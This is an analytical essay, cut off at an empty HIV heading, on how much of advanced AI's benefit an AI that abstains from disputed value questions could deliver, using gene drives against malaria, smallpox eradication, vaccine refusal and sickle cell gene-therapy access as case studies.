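# How much of advanced AI's benefit can be had without settling disputed value questions

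## The claim, and how to test it

A value-conservative AI acts where the result is clearly good by human values, and abstains where those values conflict or give no clear answer. It would cure a disease that nearly everyone wants gone, but stay out of a dispute over whether people ought to live to 150. Advanced AI may bring cures, faster science and plentiful goods, and people disagree about how much of this a value-conservative AI could deliver. Optimists think it could deliver most of it, because nearly everyone wants these things. Sceptics answer that the largest gains raise disputes over how long people should live, whether medicine should enhance healthy people, who should get the benefits, and how fast society should change.

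Hardly anyone would object to the request "cure malaria", since the disease kills upward of half a million people a year, but people agree less about how to do it. One candidate is a gene drive, a genetic modification that passes to nearly all of an animal's offspring instead of about half, and so spreads through a wild population. A drive that stops one sex of mosquito from developing would make the population crash, with a slight risk of wiping out the species. Kaebnick, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deliberate extinction by genome modification* that ending malaria requires eliminating only the parasite, *Plasmodium*. A mix of bed nets, better health care, the new vaccine and perhaps a drive that leaves mosquitoes alive but unable to carry the parasite might be enough. They add that wiping out *Plasmodium* would also be the deliberate extinction of a species, though one that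 is easier to justify.

A shared aim can give a project little protection, as events in Burkina Faso show. By July 2025 the research project Target Malaria had permits from the national biosafety and environment agencies, the approval of an ethics committee and the agreement of the villages at its field sites (Target Malaria, 2025). Kupferschmidt (2025) reports in *After ‘humiliating’ raid, Burkina Faso halts ‘gene drive’ project to fight malaria* that on 11 August the project released about 16,000 male mosquitoes that father almost only sons. These mosquitoes carried no gene drive, although the project aims to develop one. Eleven days after the release, the government ended all of the project's work in the country.

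### Why anyone would want an AI that abstains

The case for caution begins with the problem that different rules can fit the same examples. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, illustrates this with a guessing game. Someone has a category in mind and says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to it, while 4, 14 and 28 do not. "All odd numbers" fits these answers, but it also includes −1 and astronomically large numbers that the person never meant. "Odd numbers between 3 and 19" also fits and includes far fewer numbers. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" includes the fewest, but it just lists the examples, so it can't help find a new one. A conservative concept boundary is a rule that stays simple while admitting as few things as possible beyond the examples.

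Suppose an AI has seen five burritos and five other objects, and has to make a sixth burrito that is safe to eat. If it learns the simplest rule that separates the two groups, that rule may not exclude poison, because none of the examples was a poisoned burrito. Its designers could add a burrito laced with botulinum toxin and label it "no", but the AI might still accept ricin, and if they ruled out ricin, radioactive iodine. With a conservative AI, they don't have to list every poison, because it stays close to the five good burritos, which happened not to be poisonous. It also plans conservatively, buying ingredients and cooking them rather than assembling the burrito with nanomachines. If it does plan an unusual step, it can flag that step for a person to check.

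A commenter on Arbital suggests writing the idea as a penalty for the AI to minimise:

loss = 100(1 − λ) × FP + (1 − λ) × FN + λ × R

Here FP is the rate at which the AI accepts things it should have rejected, FN is the rate at which it rejects things it should have accepted, R measures how complicated its rule is, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much simplicity matters. The factor of 100 makes wrongly accepting a poisoned burrito a hundred times as bad as wrongly rejecting a good one, so an AI trained this way will reject many good ones.

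A value-conservative AI applies the asymmetry from the burrito example to human approval. Its designers would rather it missed something people want than did something they abhor. It has to avoid disagreement, and novelty matters only as a warning sign. A new malaria vaccine may be unlike anything before it and still offend almost nobody, whereas people still fight about contraception even though it is thoroughly familiar.

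Both kinds of caution have drawbacks. *AI, learn to be conservative, then learn to be less so*, a research plan for agents that infer what is acceptable from what usually happens, predicts that such an agent will at first be "far too conservative". Its example is an AI surgeon so skilled that its patients wake with little pain. Since patients usually hurt after an operation, the surgeon might hurt them to keep things normal. A value-conservative AI would fail less grotesquely, by leaving good things undone. The benefit lost this way is its *forgone value*, measured against what an AI without the rule would have delivered. The rule offers protection at little loss if few large benefits depend on disputed value questions, but if most of them do, it limits a very capable AI to minor jobs.

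Arbital also warns that a powerful AI searching hard for the best option its rule allows may find a dangerous one that the rule fails to exclude. Abstention therefore does not guarantee safety, so its drawbacks have to be weighed against an uncertain benefit.

### The claim at its strongest

Dario Amodei, a former biologist who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* about what could go right with powerful AI. In it, he calls biology the area with perhaps the greatest potential to "directly and unambiguously improve the quality of human life". He guesses that AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five or ten. He expects the results to include the prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, the prevention of Alzheimer's, and possibly cuts of 95% or more in cancer cases and deaths. He thinks the moral case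 for such advances is easy to make, since few people would defend letting children die of a disease that medicine can prevent.

Amodei's premises could support a strong case for an AI that abstains, though he does not propose one. Almost every moral and religious tradition counts early death, pain and hunger as evils, and relieving them is a large part of what AI could do for anybody. If one method offends people, an AI that outperforms human researchers has a good chance of finding another. If there is no other, abstaining only delays the benefit, because people can argue the matter out, probably better once they are healthy and fed, and then tell the AI to go ahead.

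The weak point of this case is that it combines benefits everyone wants with ones that some people would refuse or forbid. In the paragraph where Amodei uses the word "unambiguously", he moves from the defeat of smallpox to a longer healthy lifespan, more "control and freedom over our own biological processes", and everyday problems that people now consider part of the human condition. His later list of expected advances includes the elimination of most cancer, but also a doubling of the human lifespan to 150 and full control over weight, appearance and reproduction. Amodei knows that these are different sorts of thing. He predicts that screening embryos for complex traits will be controversial, and he grants that his vision "embodies values and political choices that not everyone will agree with". But he does not estimate how much of the value comes from the benefits everyone wants. If most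 of the added years come from slowing ageing rather than curing particular diseases, the claim is doubtful even in medicine, where it looks safest.

### An older form of the dispute

Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, asked a similar question in the 1960s. He coined the term "technological fix" in 1965 (Johnston 2018, *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix*). In *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (1966), Weinberg argued that a social problem exists because many people behave in ways their society finds unacceptable. The traditional remedy is to persuade or force them to change, which is slow and often fails. Building a machine takes far fewer decisions, so he asked how many social problems engineers could get around without changing anybody's attitudes. If Californians use too much water, for example, one can desalinate seawater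 instead of urging them to use less. If people insist on driving drunk, one can build cars that protect them in a crash.

Several of his examples now seem to weaken his case, because each device avoided one dispute but started another. He wanted to run the desalination plants on nuclear reactors, and nuclear power became one of the most bitterly disputed technologies. He called the intrauterine device probably the most important new fix, because a woman has to accept it only once, whereas the pill requires a new decision every day. Opponents of contraception were never going to see that as neutral engineering. He even said the hydrogen bomb came nearest to being a technological fix for war.

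Weinberg himself acknowledged much of this, writing that technological fixes tend to be "incomplete and metastable" and to replace one social problem with another. He conceded that technology would never replace social engineering, and claimed only that it could make hard problems easier and give people more time to solve them. A defender of value-conservative AI could adopt this more modest position, but would then be claiming much less than "most of the benefit".

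In 2008 Daniel Sarewitz, a science policy scholar at Arizona State University, and Richard Nelson, an economist at Columbia University, published three rules in *Nature* for telling which problems a technology can fix. Pielke's *The Covid Vaccine and Learning to Love the Technological Fix* quotes the rules in full. ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* reports the accompanying example, which contrasts vaccination with teaching reading.

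1. The technology must largely embody the cause and effect that connects the problem to its solution. A vaccine deals with almost everything that matters for preventing the disease, so it works even inside what Sarewitz and Nelson call "a notoriously dysfunctional health care system". A reading scheme depends on the teacher, the school and the child.
2. People must be able to assess the effects by relatively unambiguous or uncontroversial criteria. Pielke gives polio as an illustration: the United States had almost 58,000 cases in a single year in the early 1950s and none in 2000. No method of teaching reading has evidence like that behind it, even over a century.
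3. Research is most likely to contribute decisively when it improves a standardised technical core that already exists. Vaccine makers have had such a core for more than two hundred years, and teachers of reading have never had one.

The rules matter here because of why Sarewitz and Nelson care about technological fixes. A successful fix, in the words Pielke quotes, solves the problem "while allowing people to maintain the diversity of values and interests" that blocks other solutions. Optimists claim nearly the same about AI, and vaccination is good evidence that fixes sometimes achieve this.

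But it is weaker evidence than it seems. Vaccines have met moral opposition from the start, as ASU News notes, and Sarewitz and Nelson count them a success because the opposition failed to stop their long-term advance. A technology can pass that test by outlasting its critics, whereas a value-conservative AI has to decide before it acts whether enough people object that it should hold back. Also, the rule about criteria secures agreement only on what success would look like, and people who agree on that may still reject the means. For example, people who agree to measure success by the number of malaria cases may still disagree about releasing a gene drive. Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz (2016) propose using the rules as a screening procedure within a wider process of choosing technologies and making policy. That seems the right place for them, since it leaves the question of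 values to the wider process.

### Where a benefit becomes contested

People can come to blows over a benefit at four points, and malaria has an example of each.

| Point | What people may dispute | Malaria |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | What is sought | Whether to end the disease at all: almost nobody objects |
| Method | How to get it | Whether to release a gene drive and risk losing a species of mosquito |
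| Allocation | Who receives it | Which countries or age groups get scarce vaccine first |
| Wider effects | What it does to society | How much say foreign funders should gain over a country's health and land |

How much benefit a value-conservative AI forgoes depends on which of these disputes can stop it. Under a *narrow abstention rule*, it abstains only when people contest the aim itself. Under a *broad abstention rule*, it also abstains when they contest the method, the allocation or the wider effects. An AI following the narrow rule could release a gene drive across West Africa over the objections of governments, because everybody wants malaria gone. Under the broad rule, it might be unable to hand out vaccine, because any order of priority will displease someone. A sensible design would probably forgo an amount between the two, so it helps to estimate both.

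Abstaining from one plan need not mean abandoning the request. An AI that may not use a gene drive can still turn to vaccines and nets, and the loss is then only the difference between the two plans:

forgone value = value of the best plan − value of the best plan the rule permits

Suppose, for illustration, that the permitted tools would end malaria two years later than a gene drive would. At the present toll, about a million more people would die under the rule. That would be terrible, but far more deaths would be prevented over the following decades by ending malaria. If the permitted tools never ended malaria, the difference would grow every year. The benefit lost to a dispute over method therefore depends heavily on how good the substitutes are, whereas a dispute over the aim leaves nothing to substitute.

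Whether something counts as an aim or a method can depend on how the request is worded. One proposal is to eradicate the New World screwworm worldwide. The screwworm is a fly whose larvae eat the flesh of living animals, and its extinction could be described as the aim or as a method of protecting cattle. Most of the group around Kaebnick found the case for eradication compelling after weighing the suffering of animals and people against whatever value the species has. Nobody in that discussion wanted extinction for its own sake. A workable convention is to keep asking what a thing is for and to treat the last answer as the aim. By that convention extinction is a method here, and the narrow rule would allow it.

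### Disputes about facts, and how many objectors it takes

A benefit counts as *uncontested* when few informed people object to it on grounds of value rather than fact or cost. The test is whether an objection would remain if both sides agreed on every fact. In October 2025, the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose members include governments, private organisations and Indigenous peoples' organisations, debated the release of genetically engineered wild species. Buffalo's Fire's *IUCN supports synthetic biology despite Indigenous opposition* (2025) reports two objections. Dana Perls of Friends of the Earth said there was no evidence that the technology could be safe, a factual objection that good enough trials could answer. Indigenous-led and environmental groups said that rules for consultation and ethical standards had to come first, an objection that would remain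 even if trials showed the technology was safe.

This distinction ought to favour the optimists, since an AI that is very good at science could clear away many factual disputes. But Sarewitz (2004) argues in *How science makes environmental controversies worse* that science supplies each party to a controversy with its own body of relevant and legitimate facts, so more research can strengthen both sides' cases. People who distrust a technology for moral reasons often argue about its risks, because those are the arguments regulators will listen to. Other motives can also be involved. The North Africa Post's *Burkina Faso grounds Gates-backed mosquito project amid sovereignty, ethics row* (2025) reports that campaigners had warned of ecological risks, ethical concerns and a lack of transparency. But AFP's *Burkina stops Gates Foundation's anti-malaria campaign* (2025) describes the project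 as the latest of several non-governmental organisations to come under pressure from the country's military rulers. It is hard to tell from outside how much the decision to stop the project was about the mosquitoes.

"Contested" could mean that a majority objects, that a sizeable minority objects, or that anyone does. Counting any objection would rule out vaccination and nearly everything else. A majority threshold would rule out too little, as an IUCN vote shows. IUCN's *Moratorium on genetically engineering wild species in natural ecosystems* (2025) would have held back the release of modified organisms that can reproduce in the wild, including gene drives. It failed by one vote, according to GMWatch's *IUCN votes on gene editing in conservation* (2025), a report from the losing side. Revive & Restore, on the winning side, also calls the defeat narrow, and adds that 88% at the same congress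 voted for a synthetic biology policy that provides for case-by-case decisions. Under a majority threshold, one delegate could have moved gene drives from permitted to forbidden.

The most useful standard is to call something contested if a sizeable minority of informed people object to it. The threshold is imprecise, but it classes gene drives as contested and ending malaria as uncontested, which matches how people actually behave. The standard also needs to account for people who are undecided. IUCN (2025) describes most conservationists as undecided about synthetic biology, with small proportions for and against. Having few objectors does not amount to clear approval, so an AI that acts only on clear approval would have to wait if most of the public were undecided.

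The answer also depends on whom one asks. In June 2026, ten months after Burkina Faso closed its project, researchers at a conference in Arusha named gene-drive mosquitoes as a promising tool for eliminating malaria in Tanzania (allAfrica, *Tanzanian Researchers Adopt Gene Drive Technology As a Promising Tool Against Malaria*, 2026). Kaebnick and colleagues would give the people who live near a release the main say in most cases. They are less sure about a full extinction, because people far away also have a stake in which species survive. Mosquitoes also cross borders, so an AI could not easily respect every local decision.

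### Most of what?

The claim that a value-conservative AI would deliver "most" of the benefit requires a measure of the total benefit. For medicine, the natural unit is the life-year, one year of one person's life, or the quality-adjusted life-year, which counts a year for less when the person's health is poor. Choosing a unit still leaves open whose years to count. A *person-affecting view* counts only people who exist now or who will exist whatever we choose, while an *impersonal view* also counts everyone who might come to exist.

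Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose undisputed cures give ten more years to each of eight billion living people, for a total of 80 billion life-years. Suppose also that a disputed decision about the size of the future population adds a trillion people who would otherwise never live, at 80 years each, for a total of 80 trillion life-years. On the person-affecting view, those extra lives don't count as a benefit, so an AI that stayed out of the dispute would deliver all of the benefit. On the impersonal view, they do count, and the same AI would deliver about 0.1% of it.

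The impersonal view does not always support the sceptics. If an AI lowered the risk of human extinction, which few would oppose, then on the impersonal view its benefits would include all the later lives this made possible, and the uncontested share could be enormous. That depends on whether survival alone secures most of the value of the long-run future. Some philosophers hold that it does not, because the best futures are a narrow target that humanity would miss without settling disputed questions. Under the person-affecting view, later lives mostly drop out. Any change as large as the end of malaria alters who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations almost everyone alive is somebody who would not otherwise have been born. In practice, this limits the benefits that count mainly to those for people now living.

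Contested benefits are also hard to measure, because people who object to them don't see forgoing them as a loss. Someone who thinks a lifespan of 150 would be bad for humanity will count it as zero or negative. The practical approach is to value each contested benefit as its supporters would and treat the result as an upper limit on what a value-conservative AI would forgo.

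## Ending infectious disease: smallpox and malaria

A value-conservative AI seems more likely to deliver most of the benefit in infectious disease than in any other area. Nobody argues that people should suffer from smallpox, and people eradicated it without AI. In 1966 the disease infected 10 to 15 million people and killed 1.5 to 2 million of them, according to the Center for Global Development's *Eradicating Smallpox*. It left most survivors with deep scars and blinded some. The last endemic case occurred in Somalia in October 1977.

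### How smallpox ended

Smallpox was unusually easy to eradicate. It passed directly from person to person and had no animal host, and its rash made cases easy to spot. One dose of vaccine protected a person for at least ten years, and the freeze-dried version needed no refrigeration.

Even so, the World Health Organization (WHO) made little progress at first. It left mass vaccination to national governments. Some Indian districts reached 90% coverage, but outbreaks continued in slums and remote villages. Some health workers in these districts met their quotas by vaccinating the same schoolchildren repeatedly. From 1967 the WHO ran an intensified campaign with its own staff and budget. Vaccinators got a two-pronged needle that stretched each vial four times as far and took 15 minutes to learn to use. Teams increasingly searched for cases, isolated the patients and vaccinated everybody nearby,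 rather than trying to reach everyone. This stopped transmission even in Ethiopia during a civil war.

The intensified campaign cost about $300 million, two thirds of it paid by the countries that still had smallpox. The WHO, in Channels TV's *How We Eradicated Smallpox* (2020), estimates that eradication has saved the world more than $1 billion a year since 1980. A lecture published by Bibliotheca Alexandrina quotes another WHO estimate, that smallpox would otherwise have killed some 40 million people over two decades. By that estimate, the campaign cost about $7.50 for each death avoided.

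The campaign's two main backers were the Soviet Union, which proposed it in 1958 and supplied most of the vaccine, and the United States, which led the intensified phase. *Smallpox Eradication*, a case study from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains why these Cold War enemies worked together. Travellers from India and Pakistan brought hundreds of cases a year into the Soviet Union. The United States no longer had smallpox but still vaccinated its children, and the vaccine killed nine Americans in 1968. Both governments also wanted to impress poorer countries, and one American official said he spoke "only of hardheaded self-interest". The WHO gave them a forum that neither controlled, and the doctors quietly sorted out problems such as weak batches of Soviet vaccine.

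This history supports the optimists, because the two governments agreed on a result while disagreeing about almost everything else. An AI looking for uncontested benefits would not need people to agree on their reasons for wanting them. But the economist Scott Barrett notes in *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (2007) that the campaign struggled for funds even though its benefits exceeded its costs by more than 400 to 1, and he concludes that its success was not inevitable. For years the campaign lacked money, staff and good information about where the cases were, and a capable AI could help with all of these without settling any question of values.

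### What people disputed even there

The historian Paul Greenough documented how some American doctors working for the WHO intimidated local health officials and resorted to force between 1973 and 1975, in the last stages of the smallpox campaign in South Asia. Nepali Times' *How Nepal eradicated the smallpox virus* recounts a case from Bihar in 1975, when health officials went to a tribal person's house with police. It adds that forced vaccination was uncommon, in South Asia as elsewhere. Force helped contain outbreaks, but it angered health workers and the public and may have turned some people against later vaccination campaigns.

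Under the broad abstention rule, an AI could not have used the police. It could have explained the vaccine better and sent vaccinators when working people were at home, both of which the programme often failed to do. Eradication would probably have taken longer. By late 1973 only five countries still had endemic smallpox, so each month of delay would have killed far fewer people than in 1966. Delay was still dangerous, since refugees had already carried the virus back into Bangladesh once. The narrow rule would have permitted force because nobody disputed the aim, which is a good reason to be uneasy about that rule.

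Many of the people in India who resisted smallpox vaccination objected to the government rather than to ending the disease. Their resistance was understandable, because the government was running a coercive family planning campaign at the same time. California Healthline's *Bodies Remember* describes how the distrust created by that campaign extended to the smallpox vaccinators who came to people's homes.

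After smallpox was eradicated, a second dispute began over whether to destroy the remaining virus, and governments have argued about it for decades. Two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, still hold the virus, as the American Museum of Natural History notes. Destroying it would remove one possible source of an accident or a weapon, but keeping it lets researchers test drugs and vaccines in case somebody else has a hidden supply. Both sides want smallpox never to return, so they differ mainly over which risk is larger. The dispute has taken very little away from the benefit of eradication. Abstention is still awkward here, because an AI that stayed out of the dispute would leave the virus in the freezers, which is the outcome one side wants.

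### Malaria and the tools that few people oppose

People have tried to eradicate seven diseases worldwide, and CSIS counts only smallpox as a success. The malaria campaign failed because it had to suppress mosquitoes as well as treat people. In 2024, malaria caused 282 million cases and killed about 610,000 people (Lakshminarayanan, Tiley and colleagues, 2026, *Modelling modified insect release interventions for malaria control*). Africa had 95% of the deaths, and about three quarters of those who died there were children under five.

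The existing tools against malaria have done a great deal, and few people object to them on grounds of value. Think Global Health's *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos* puts the deaths averted since 2000 at 14 million. Insecticide-treated bed nets have contributed most. Many mosquitoes now survive the usual insecticide, so newer nets add a chemical, PBO, that restores much of its effect. *The potential of gene drives in malaria vector species to control malaria* (Hancock, North and colleagues, 2024) cites a 63% lower risk of infection with these nets than with the older kind, and an efficacy of 36% against clinical malaria for RTS,S, the first approved vaccine. Countries are now also rolling out a second vaccine, R21.

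Burkina Faso, which shut down Target Malaria's mosquito project in August 2025, shows how much these tools can still achieve. Its reported malaria cases fell by 32% between 2024 and 2025, and reported deaths fell from about 3,500 to just under 2,000, according to allAfrica's *Burkina Faso Records Dramatic Drop in Malaria Burden* (2026). The health minister credits nearly 15 million new nets, preventive drugs for four million people, vaccination and better living conditions, among other things (TechNet-21's *Burkina Faso records an exceptional 32% decline in malaria cases in 2025*). Vaccination reached all 70 health districts only from August, so it explains at most part of the fall. One good year is weak evidence of a trend, since malaria varies with the rains. But Malawi reported a similar drop, from 2.4 million cases in the first half of 2025 to 1.8 million in the first half of 2026, which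 officials attribute largely to nets (allAfrica's *Malawi Records Sharp Drop in Malaria Cases* (2026)).

Elsewhere malaria control is weakening. Cases in Ethiopia rose by 2.9 million between 2023 and 2024. An insecticide-resistant mosquito from Asia is spreading through African cities, and the parasite is becoming less sensitive to the main drugs. Malaria programmes had $3.9 billion in 2024, against a target of $9.3 billion. Control also depends on people accepting the tools. Namibia's last spraying campaign reached only about 40% of targeted homes, below the recommended 85%, and the health ministry blames low household participation (Xinhua's *Malaria kills 122 in Namibia as cases top 122,000* (2026)).

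### How a gene drive spreads

A gene drive needs neither a yearly budget nor an open front door. It works like this:

1. Researchers insert a package of DNA at a chosen spot on a mosquito chromosome. The package makes Cas9, an enzyme that cuts DNA, and a guide molecule that leads Cas9 to the same spot on other chromosomes. It may also carry a useful trait.
2. The modified mosquito mates with a wild one. Their offspring get one chromosome with the package and a matching one without it.
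3. In the cells that will become the offspring's eggs or sperm, Cas9 cuts the chromosome that lacks the package.
4. The cell repairs the cut by using the other chromosome as a template, and so copies the package across. Both chromosomes now have it, and nearly all of the next generation inherit it.

Habtewold, Lwetoijera and colleagues (2025), in *Gene-drive-capable mosquitoes suppress patient-derived malaria in Tanzania*, found that about 94% of offspring inherited the malaria-suppressing trait when a parent also carried Cas9, compared with 48% in ordinary crosses. For safety, they kept Cas9 in a separate strain so that the trait could not spread by itself.

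A little arithmetic shows why a drive can spread even if it harms the mosquito. Suppose that mosquito numbers are steady, that a carrier passes the drive to a fraction *d* of its offspring, and that a female with one copy lays a fraction *w* of the normal number of eggs. While the drive is rare, each carrier then leaves on average

carriers in the next generation = d × (1 + w)

For an ordinary harmless gene, *d* is 0.5 and *w* is 1, so the result is 1 and the gene doesn't spread. Hancock and colleagues assume that *d* is 0.975 and that one-copy females lay 35% fewer eggs. The result is then about 1.6, so the number of carriers would grow about a hundredfold in ten generations if they stayed rare. If one-copy females were sterile, the result would be 0.975 and the drive would die out.

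Researchers can use this in two ways. A suppression drive disrupts a gene that females need. In the design that Hancock and colleagues modelled, females with two copies of the drive can neither breed nor bite, while males stay healthy and pass it on. Science News' *Who decides whether to use gene drives against malaria-carrying mosquitoes?* reports that such a drive wiped out caged populations in eight to twelve generations in one laboratory study. A modification drive leaves the mosquitoes alive but makes them bad at carrying malaria. The Tanzanian strain makes two antimicrobial substances, one from a frog and the other from the honeybee, which delay the parasite's development. The modification also shortens the female's life, so she is less likely to live long enough to infect anyone. It worked against parasites from naturally infected children, whereas earlier tests had used old laboratory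 parasites.

Drives can fail because a cell sometimes repairs the cut without copying the package, leaving a sequence that Cas9 no longer recognises. If the altered gene still works, mosquitoes that carry it will outbreed the others and the drive will stop working. Newer designs cut at several places to make this less likely.

### The objections and the Burkina Faso halt

The most serious value objection concerns consent, and more research on mosquitoes would not settle who is entitled to give it. A person can refuse a vaccine or choose not to use a bed net, but nobody can opt out of a genetic change to the local mosquitoes. A country can't opt out either if its neighbour releases genetically modified mosquitoes. Malaria Consortium's *Critical conversations on genetic control strategies for malaria control in East Africa* warns that without a regional framework, mosquitoes crossing borders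 could cause diplomatic trouble.

The objection to removing a species is also about values, but it partly assumes that a suppression drive would eliminate the species, which may be wrong. In Hancock and colleagues' model, suppression drives cut the number of biting females by an average of 72% to 98% after twelve years, depending on the area. In some places the mosquito died out, but wild ones later returned. A modification drive would not aim at extinction, but it would still permanently alter a wild species, and some people object to that in itself. A drive could also spread to closely related species through interbreeding.

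Both objections matter more if a gene drive can't be reversed. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues note that a counter-drive can reverse some drives, but that would mean releasing more engineered mosquitoes to deal with the first ones. Other worries are factual. Think Global Health raises the possibility that a drive might target the wrong species, since several carry malaria in Africa, or that climate change might move the mosquitoes after a country has approved a release. Field trials and better models could answer much of this.

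People in Burkina Faso objected to the project for several kinds of reasons. Campaigners told Semafor that it endangered the country's "health sovereignty". They could have accepted every fact about the mosquitoes and still objected to foreign organisations having such influence. Radar Africa's *Burkina Faso blocks Gates malaria plan* reports that a spokesperson for a coalition against the project wanted safer alternatives first. How safe those alternatives are is mostly a question of fact. The project was also attacked by online disinformation campaigns. Correcting the false stories would remove some of the opposition, but probably not most of it, because the military government had already broken with France and was suspicious of Western organisations. The government sealed the project's facilities and said it would destroy the remaining samples (APA News' *Burkina Faso ends flagship malaria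 project*).

This distrust is hard to classify because it is partly a belief about how foreign funders behave, which could be mistaken, and partly a view about who ought to be in charge. Changing who runs the trials might reduce it more than another safety study would. Think Global Health proposes that African-led groups independent of the developers should test the mosquitoes, with national authorities approving each trial and the developers supplying the insects and data.

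As of August 2026, nobody had released gene-drive mosquitoes in Africa. Target Malaria is still working in Uganda with strains that carry no drive, and has no release planned. Equatorial Guinea has partnered with the University of California Malaria Initiative and is considering gene drives as part of its malaria strategy. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine has announced a study of genetically modified mosquitoes in Djibouti (LSHTM's *New study to evaluate genetically modified mosquitoes for malaria control in Djibouti*).

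### What an AI would lose by leaving gene drives alone

Hancock and colleagues simulated gene drive releases in sixteen areas of West Africa, each of about 12,000 square kilometres, and tracked malaria cases among children under five for twelve years. In the eight areas with the most malaria, they compared a programme of RTS,S vaccine and PBO nets with and without gene drives. The last column below, calculated from their results, shows the forgone value, which is the share of the combined programme's benefit lost when gene drives are left out.

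| Mosquitoes given the drive | Extra cases averted by adding drives | Benefit lost without drives |
|---|---|---|
| *Anopheles gambiae* and *An. coluzzii* | 60–170% | 38–63% |
| These and *An. arabiensis* | 116–226% | 54–69% |
| These and *An. funestus* | 210–397% | 68–80% |

On these figures, an AI restricted to vaccines and nets would lose between about two fifths and four fifths of the benefit, which is bad for the optimists' case. But the figures probably overstate the loss, because in the model mosquitoes never evolve resistance that would defeat the drive and no infected travellers enter the area. Hancock and colleagues advise against reading the results as precise predictions for particular places.

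The comparison also assumes the permitted tools stay at roughly their 2024 quality. An AI able to engineer a reliable gene drive could presumably improve on a vaccine with 36% efficacy, and nobody would object if it did. Some methods of attacking mosquitoes, unlike gene drives, also don't spread by themselves. South African scientists have spent a decade learning to breed and sterilise male *An. arabiensis*, a species that often escapes nets and indoor spraying because it bites and rests outdoors. Wild females mate only once, so one that mates with a sterile male leaves no young (Wits University's *The future of malaria control is … more mosquitoes?* (2026)). Because the sterile males leave no descendants, a country can stop releasing them whenever it likes, but it has to keep paying for new males for as long as it uses the method.

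Gene drives would keep their advantage in places health workers can't reach. Hancock and colleagues point to war zones, where a drive could spread naturally or drones could release mosquitoes carrying it. Better vaccines would not help much there unless someone could deliver them.

This rough calculation assumes that vaccines and better nets would prevent a quarter of today's malaria deaths, that deaths fall in line with cases, and that the first row of the table holds everywhere. Adding gene drives would then raise the share of deaths prevented from 25% to between 40% and 68%. Without them, roughly 90,000 to 260,000 more people would die each year until something better came along. Medical Brief reports an estimate that a global immunisation programme has averted 154 million deaths in 50 years, or about three million a year. The additional malaria deaths would equal 3% to 8% of that yearly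 figure. A great many children would die, but most of the benefit of fighting infection would remain.

The loss is smaller still if the AI is allowed to help with everything short of a release. It could study the ecological risks, design a gene drive that is easier to reverse, and leave the decision to the governments concerned. If they agreed to a release, the AI's caution would only have delayed it by the years they took to decide.

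### Vaccine refusal

Vaccines are now a weaker example of something everyone wants. In September 2025, Florida's surgeon general announced a plan to end all of the state's vaccine mandates, arguing that government has no business telling people what to put in their bodies. Two months later, Canada lost its measles elimination status after the virus had spread there for a year. The measles vaccine prevented nearly 94 million of the 154 million deaths that vaccines have prevented, so refusing it puts a large part of their proven benefit at risk.

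Hardly any of the people who refuse vaccination want measles back. Some believe false claims about side effects, and others distrust the officials or companies involved. The Florida argument is different, because a person could think the vaccine safe and effective and still oppose making it compulsory. The dispute is therefore mainly over a method, compulsion, as it was in Bihar in 1975. An AI could still invent vaccines, make them cheaper and offer them to anyone who wanted one. For many diseases that would secure most of the benefit, since a vaccinated person is protected even if the neighbours are not. Measles is harder, because it spreads so easily that about 95% of people need to be immune to stop it, and babies too young for the vaccine depend on the immunity of those around them.

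The definition of an uncontested benefit counts only *informed* objectors, so an AI could disregard refusals based on false claims. It should do so cautiously, because people who seem misinformed may have good reason to refuse. Nepali Times reports that smallpox workers dismissed hesitant villagers as superstitious and backward when some had good reason to be wary. An AI could instead try to change people's minds, and might be very good at it, but many people who accept vaccines would object to a machine trying to persuade whole populations.

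## Deciding who gets a new treatment

New treatments are usually scarce at first, so delivering one tends to require ranking patients, which the broad abstention rule may forbid. Two recent examples are a gene therapy priced at $2.2 million per patient and an HIV drug that may soon cost $40 a year.

### A gene therapy for sickle cell disease

Sickle cell disease is caused by an inherited fault in haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. The fault bends red blood cells into a crescent shape, and the bent cells block small blood vessels and cause attacks of severe pain. Casgevy, made by Vertex and CRISPR Therapeutics, treats the cause of the disease. Doctors collect blood stem cells from the patient, and a laboratory edits them with Cas9, the cutting enzyme that gene drives also use. The edit makes the cells produce fetal haemoglobin, a form that people normally stop making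 after birth and that keeps red cells from sickling. Before returning the edited cells, doctors destroy the patient's existing bone marrow with what the FDA, the American drug regulator, calls a high-intensity preparatory treatment (FDA, 2026).

Casgevy, which the United States approved in December 2023, costs $2.2 million, according to Fierce Pharma's *Vertex's Casgevy breaks ground with 1st commercial patient infusions*. Almost two years after approval, only 39 people had received it (CRISPR Therapeutics, 2025). Another 30 received it in the last quarter of 2025, for a total of about 70 (CRISPR Therapeutics, 2026). These figures include people with beta thalassaemia, a related blood disorder that Casgevy also treats.

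Treatment has since sped up. Sales reached $99 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Biotech Times' *CRISPR Therapeutics posts $99m CASGEVY quarter as pipeline advances* (2026). At the 2025 revenue of about $1.8 million per patient treated, that suggests roughly 55 people received the therapy that quarter.

Price is only part of the reason for the low numbers. About 90% of American patients have insurance that will pay. A laboratory also has to edit each patient's cells separately, and the patient needs a hospital that can perform a stem cell transplant. Vertex had set up 45 treatment centres by late 2024 and was aiming for 75 worldwide. In July 2026 the United States lowered the minimum age from 12 to 2, which made about 5,500 more people eligible. At 55 patients a quarter, treating just those 5,500 would take 25 years. Britain lowered its minimum age to 5 in October, its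 medicines regulator announced (MHRA, 2026).

Most people with sickle cell disease live in sub-Saharan Africa. By August 2026 regulators had approved Casgevy, a treatment for the disease, in 39 countries, all in North America, Europe or the Middle East, according to CRISPR Therapeutics (2026). The price and the need for a transplant hospital were enough to exclude African patients, without anyone having to decide that they should come last. If an AI had invented Casgevy but declined to take a view on who should get it, it would have left that order of priority in place.

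### A drug that prevents HIV

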